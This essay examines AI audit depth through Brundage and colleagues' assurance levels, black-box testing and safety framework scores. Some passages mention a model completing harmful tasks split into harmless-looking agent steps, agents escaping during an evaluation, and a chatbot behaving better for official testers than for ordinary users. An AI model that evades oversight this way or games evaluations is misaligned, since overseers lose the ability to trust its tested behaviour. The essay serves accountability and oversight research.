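Two Illinois auditors could give the same company a clean report in 2028, one after three weeks of reading its documents and the other after a year of checking them against its logs. A reader of the published summaries might not be able to tell the two audits apart. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to address this problem. Each level specifies how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor accepted on the company's word. Asking how much an outsider with an ordinary account can check, and how much they have to accept on the company's word, shows what a black-box audit can contribute.

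### What the auditor takes on trust

The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' own loose estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
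| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, samples of training logs, unredacted safety cases, records of decisions, staff from several teams | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | The weights of every model, and any system, process or decision | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
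| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several unconnected audit teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the audit team had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could state that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. At AAL-4, such statements should hold even if a rich and determined company were trying to cheat. The two lower levels mostly catch mistakes and carelessness, and only the upper two are meant to catch fraud.

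Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because, when they surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compared AAL-1 to the external evaluations that AI companies already used. Brundage and colleagues concede that an engagement as short as AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit in some other industries.

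An uninvited tester using an ordinary account on a public chatbot has too little access to reach even AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 access as "black-box", but it includes output probabilities, the model's written reasoning and the ability to switch off safety filters.

The agreements of late 2026 give some evaluators material that belongs to AAL-2, such as internal transcripts and staff interviews, so AAL-1 may no longer be the highest level evaluators reach. To reach AAL-2, however, an evaluator also has to base its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, and the work under those agreements has barely begun.

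### Why the two highest levels are out of reach

An auditor at AAL-3 or AAL-4 has to know that the company has left out nothing important. This is very hard because small actions can have large consequences. An employee can disable a safety feature with a brief edit or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Showing that neither has happened requires accounting for nearly everything the company does with its computers.

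The information that would reassure outsiders is often what a company or government most needs to protect. Arms-control inspectors have the same difficulty, since a close look at a warhead would confirm that it exists but also reveal how to build one. Brundage and colleagues suggest vetting auditors strictly and dividing the secrets among them. They also hope for technical solutions such as zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that could let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data. These proofs currently take too much computation to be practical on large systems.

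Finally, the auditor has to know that a finding still holds an hour later. Brundage and colleagues propose data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. A data centre could then continuously send out a small, agreed signal about what its computers are doing, and nobody could send commands back in through the connection.

In January 2026, they thought that AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they labelled both dates uncertain. One ingredient was software that lets an evaluator and a developer work together without seeing each other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had by then got it to work, but only on small systems outside normal production.

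### Why the audit covers the company

Most evaluations examine a model, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the danger the company poses. They call this mistake an abstraction error and describe four ways auditors can make it.

- The auditor tests the best-behaved product and misses a riskier one. A flawless evaluation of ChatGPT in June 2026 would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.
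- The company changes the system around the model after the audit. It might relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some users to a different model.
- Each part is safe, but the assembled system is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may complete the same task in harmless-looking pieces, spread over many steps by software that gives it tools.
- The company guards the product well and the weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

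To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine evidence about the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for its own computing power may not know what its staff are running, or may be hiding something. Evidence about governance, such as whether the person who wrote a safety report would have lost a bonus by delaying a release, helps the auditor decide how far to trust everything else.

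The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument earlier, in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email lures someone to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

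Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their argument has limits. It mainly concerns deliberate misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and bias. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training and testing models is useful.

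Their argument supports only part of the case for auditing companies. It shows that testing a model alone is not enough, but most of the defences they recommend, such as email scanners and tools that detect fake accounts, are outside the developer as well as the model. The support is strongest on monitoring. They think developers of closed models can identify misuse more easily by reviewing an account's history than by judging each request as it arrives, but they found no reliable public evidence of how well companies do this. An auditor with access to a company's monitoring records could supply some of that evidence.

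Neither approach fully covers what happens after a customer builds on the model. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where it will operate. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. An audit of the developer cannot do this for every hospital and bank that uses its model. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk uses need their own assessments.

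### The two approaches side by side

The table compares an uninvited black-box audit of a released product with the kind of full framework Brundage and colleagues propose. No developer yet works under a full framework of this kind.

| | Black-box audit | Full accountability framework |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The product as users meet it | The company: its models, hardware, safeguards and decisions |
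| Access | Inputs and outputs | Model internals, records, staff and, at higher levels, premises |
| Standard | Chosen by the auditor, or set by a law on outcomes | The company's own promises, the law and industry practice |
| Who can start it | Anyone with an account | The developer, or a regulator where the law allows |
| Who can stop it | The developer can close accounts or sue, but other testers can continue | The developer, unless a law or contract prevents it |
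| Publication | The auditor decides | A summary or redacted report for the public, and the full report for the board and sometimes a regulator |
| How long the result stays valid | Until the product changes, often without notice | Until a stated condition changes; reviews of governance once or twice a year |
| Consequences | Bad publicity, lost customers, sometimes an official investigation | Required repairs, loss of certification, or penalties, if someone has the power to impose them |

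The black-box audit does better in the rows on starting, stopping and publication, and the framework does better in most of the others. How much each advantage matters depends on the claim.

### A constructed claim about refusals

Suppose a developer announces, "Our model refuses requests for working instructions for making a nerve agent." This claim, the one in the next part, and the figures in both are invented examples.

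A black-box auditor writes 200 wordings of the request and sends each 15 times, for a total of 3,000 prompts. If any answer contains working instructions, the claim is false, and the auditor can prove it without the developer's help. An expert has to confirm that the instructions would work, and the auditor should tell the developer before publishing.

Suppose instead that the product refuses all 3,000 times. The auditor has good evidence about those 200 wordings and weaker evidence about others. Repeating a wording shows whether the product refuses it consistently, but does not show how the product would respond to a different one. If 1.5% of all similar wordings reliably got through, the chance that 200 chosen at random would include none of them is

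0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of such wordings reliably work. A determined attacker could try several hundred. The usual limits of sampling apply too, since the auditor's wordings may not resemble an attacker's.

The developer also made its claim about the model, while the auditor tested a product with filters. An AAL-2 auditor can remove the filters and send the same 3,000 prompts. If the model then gives working instructions 240 times (8%), the developer's claim is wrong as written, even though the product refuses.

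The AAL-2 auditor can also check whether the tested version is the one the public uses, and whether the company published all of its own tests or only the favourable ones. The auditor might then report that the product refused every request under a particular filter setting, and that the finding lapses if the company changes the filter. This is a much better answer than the black-box auditor could give, but the black-box audit still provided evidence, and one successful prompt would have disproved the claim.

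### A constructed claim about internal use

Now suppose that the developer announces: "No model was used internally before its safety tests were finished." The black-box auditor has nothing to test. The product gives the same answers whether employees first used the model a week before the tests ended or a week after. In terms of probability, if C is the claim and A is any set of answers,

P(A | C) = P(A | not C)

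and Bayes' rule then gives P(C | A) = P(C). A reader who thought the claim 70% likely before the audit should still think it 70% likely after 3 million prompts. Asking the chatbot about its own history would not help, because the model has no reliable record of when staff used it. Someone might reason that a company with a badly behaved product is probably careless about procedure too, but that is a guess about the company's character.

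An auditor inside the company can investigate the claim, but first has to agree with the company on what its terms mean. Running a safety test uses the model, so the claim needs an exception for testers. The auditor also has to settle which tests count, who declares them finished, and whether a version saved halfway through training counts as a model. If the auditor settles these questions only after reading the logs, the company can choose definitions that make the claim true.

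At AAL-1, the framework's lowest level, the company would probably provide a signed statement that it had followed the rule, and the auditor would mostly have to accept it. The signature might matter in court, but for this claim the statement otherwise adds little to a press release.

At AAL-2 the auditor can compare dates. Suppose the company lists 40 models that staff used during the year, and two of them went into use before their tests were finished. An auditor who checks ten models at random would miss both

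(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 56%

of the time. Checking 20 would reduce that chance to about 24%, and checking all 40 would remove it. Comparing 40 pairs of dates should not take long, so the auditor has little reason to take a sample here.

The list itself may be incomplete. At AAL-3, the auditor would compare the company's records of training runs with its total use of computing power. Suppose the company used 10²⁷ FLOP in the year and its records account for 97% of that. The missing 3% is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. The company could therefore have trained a model on GPT-4's scale without listing it. Most of the gap would probably come from failed experiments and poor bookkeeping, but an auditor at this level would have to check whether it did.

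A true claim can also be a poor safeguard. OpenAI could have fully kept this promise in July 2026 and still have caused the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents escaped during an evaluation. Auditors can more easily check whether a company kept its promises than get it to make the right ones.

### Depth comes with permission

The auditor of the first claim needed only an account, while the auditor of the second needed the company's cooperation at every step. The Frontier Model Forum, stating the developers' position, says that developers engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. Both rules are reasonable, since testing a half-trained model may reveal little and every extra document could leak. But they let the developer being assessed decide which signals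 are meaningful and what information is necessary.

The need for a developer's consent affects which companies are examined as well as how closely. Suppose four of ten developers let auditors in. Deep audits of those four reveal nothing about the other six, which may well include the careless ones. An outsider with ten accounts can put the same questions to all ten products. Brundage and colleagues propose a partial remedy from financial auditing, in which the auditor should assume the worst when a company withholds evidence without good reason, and report accordingly. This works only once a company has hired an auditor.

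Outside evaluators may also have fewer reasons to overlook a model's dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer has little incentive to build the most powerful hacking tool it can from its own model. If the tool worked, the company would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous product, and it might be unable to prevent misuse. An independent team has no product to defend, although Narayanan and Kapoor warn that its funders may have interests of their own.

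Testing with the developer's permission can keep prompts confidential, a protection that uninvited testers lack. Every prompt they send arrives on the developer's servers, where staff could read it and train the next version to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of confidential testing in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The aim is sensible, but outside experts would need to verify the set-up because the assurance comes from the company under test.

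The conflict between access and independence therefore results from present arrangements, and institutions could reduce it. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require that someone other than the company pay the auditors, and that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and inspect the auditors' work. Such an auditor could have more access than any evaluator has today and less reason to please the company. Until a law gives auditors a right of access on those terms, a developer can end most deep examinations by declining to renew them, though it cannot end the public's black-box testing that way.

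### What public documents alone allow

Outsiders can also examine a company without its permission by reading what it publishes. Since an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks that explain how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve against 65 criteria drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

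Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the novelty of the field cannot fully explain the low scores. The gap between this hypothetical company and the median was widest in governance, where they scored 75% and 20%. Governance is also where companies could most easily copy established industries, because naming a senior risk officer requires no new science. Only Anthropic described a comparable role in detail.

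These ratings have some of the strengths of a black-box audit. The companies could not veto them, they cover companies that admit no auditors, and Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores so that others could check them. The method can also show changes over time, and they found that some commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear explanation.

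But these scores rate what a company has written down, and Stelling and colleagues say that it may do more or less than that. They also say that they recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. Even an auditor with the unredacted files would face some of the gap between documents and conduct because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, documentation describes the intended design at one point in time, which may differ from how a system works in practice.

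The most useful finding for auditors is that many frameworks use vague wording, such as that a company "may consider" a serious step like pausing development or will act "as appropriate". All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Several also measure a company's risk against its competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company violating its framework.

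Vague wording in a developer's framework weakens deep audits as well as outside readings. This will be a problem for the yearly audits in Illinois, and it already is for California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### When each approach is enough

A black-box audit is enough when the claim concerns what a released product does and the harm lies in the output itself. An auditor can measure whether a hiring tool favours one group, or how often a chatbot gives voters wrong information, without knowing why. A black-box audit can also disprove a claim that a released product never does something. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that full access to how a developer built a system is often unnecessary, because an audit that anyone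 can repeat across many systems cannot be tailored to the features of each.

Auditors need inside access to check claims about internal models, security, past decisions or the absence of a dangerous ability, though not every claim needs the highest level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The AAL-2 goal seems right for the claim about internal use, which would barely be checked at AAL-1. No available audit is enough to catch a company with an incentive to lie and the skill to hide it, so a regulator should not treat an AAL-2 report as ruling out deception.

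The two approaches work better together. Auditors could publish a set of harmless prompts with the answers they received, so that outsiders could repeat them and notice when the audit's conclusion might no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues think that such methods may detect significant changes to a model's weights, but nobody yet understands their limits well. Outsiders can also embarrass a lenient auditor. If an auditor certifies that a product refuses a class of request and a student gets it to answer one the next day, other clients and regulators will notice.

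In a conversation published by Lawfare, Brundage discussed the "Volkswagen problem" of protecting safety evaluations from deception. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on public roads and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. They did not need the company's permission. The road tests showed that something was wrong but not what had caused it. Volkswagen admitted to the software in 2015, after American regulators pressed for an explanation and threatened not to approve its models for the following year.

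The researchers were independent and the regulators had the power to demand an answer, so together they exposed the software faster than either group would have alone. Outside researchers and regulators could similarly expose a chatbot that behaves better for official testers than for ordinary users. They could not do this with a model that only a company's own staff can run, because outsiders would be unable to test it in ordinary use.
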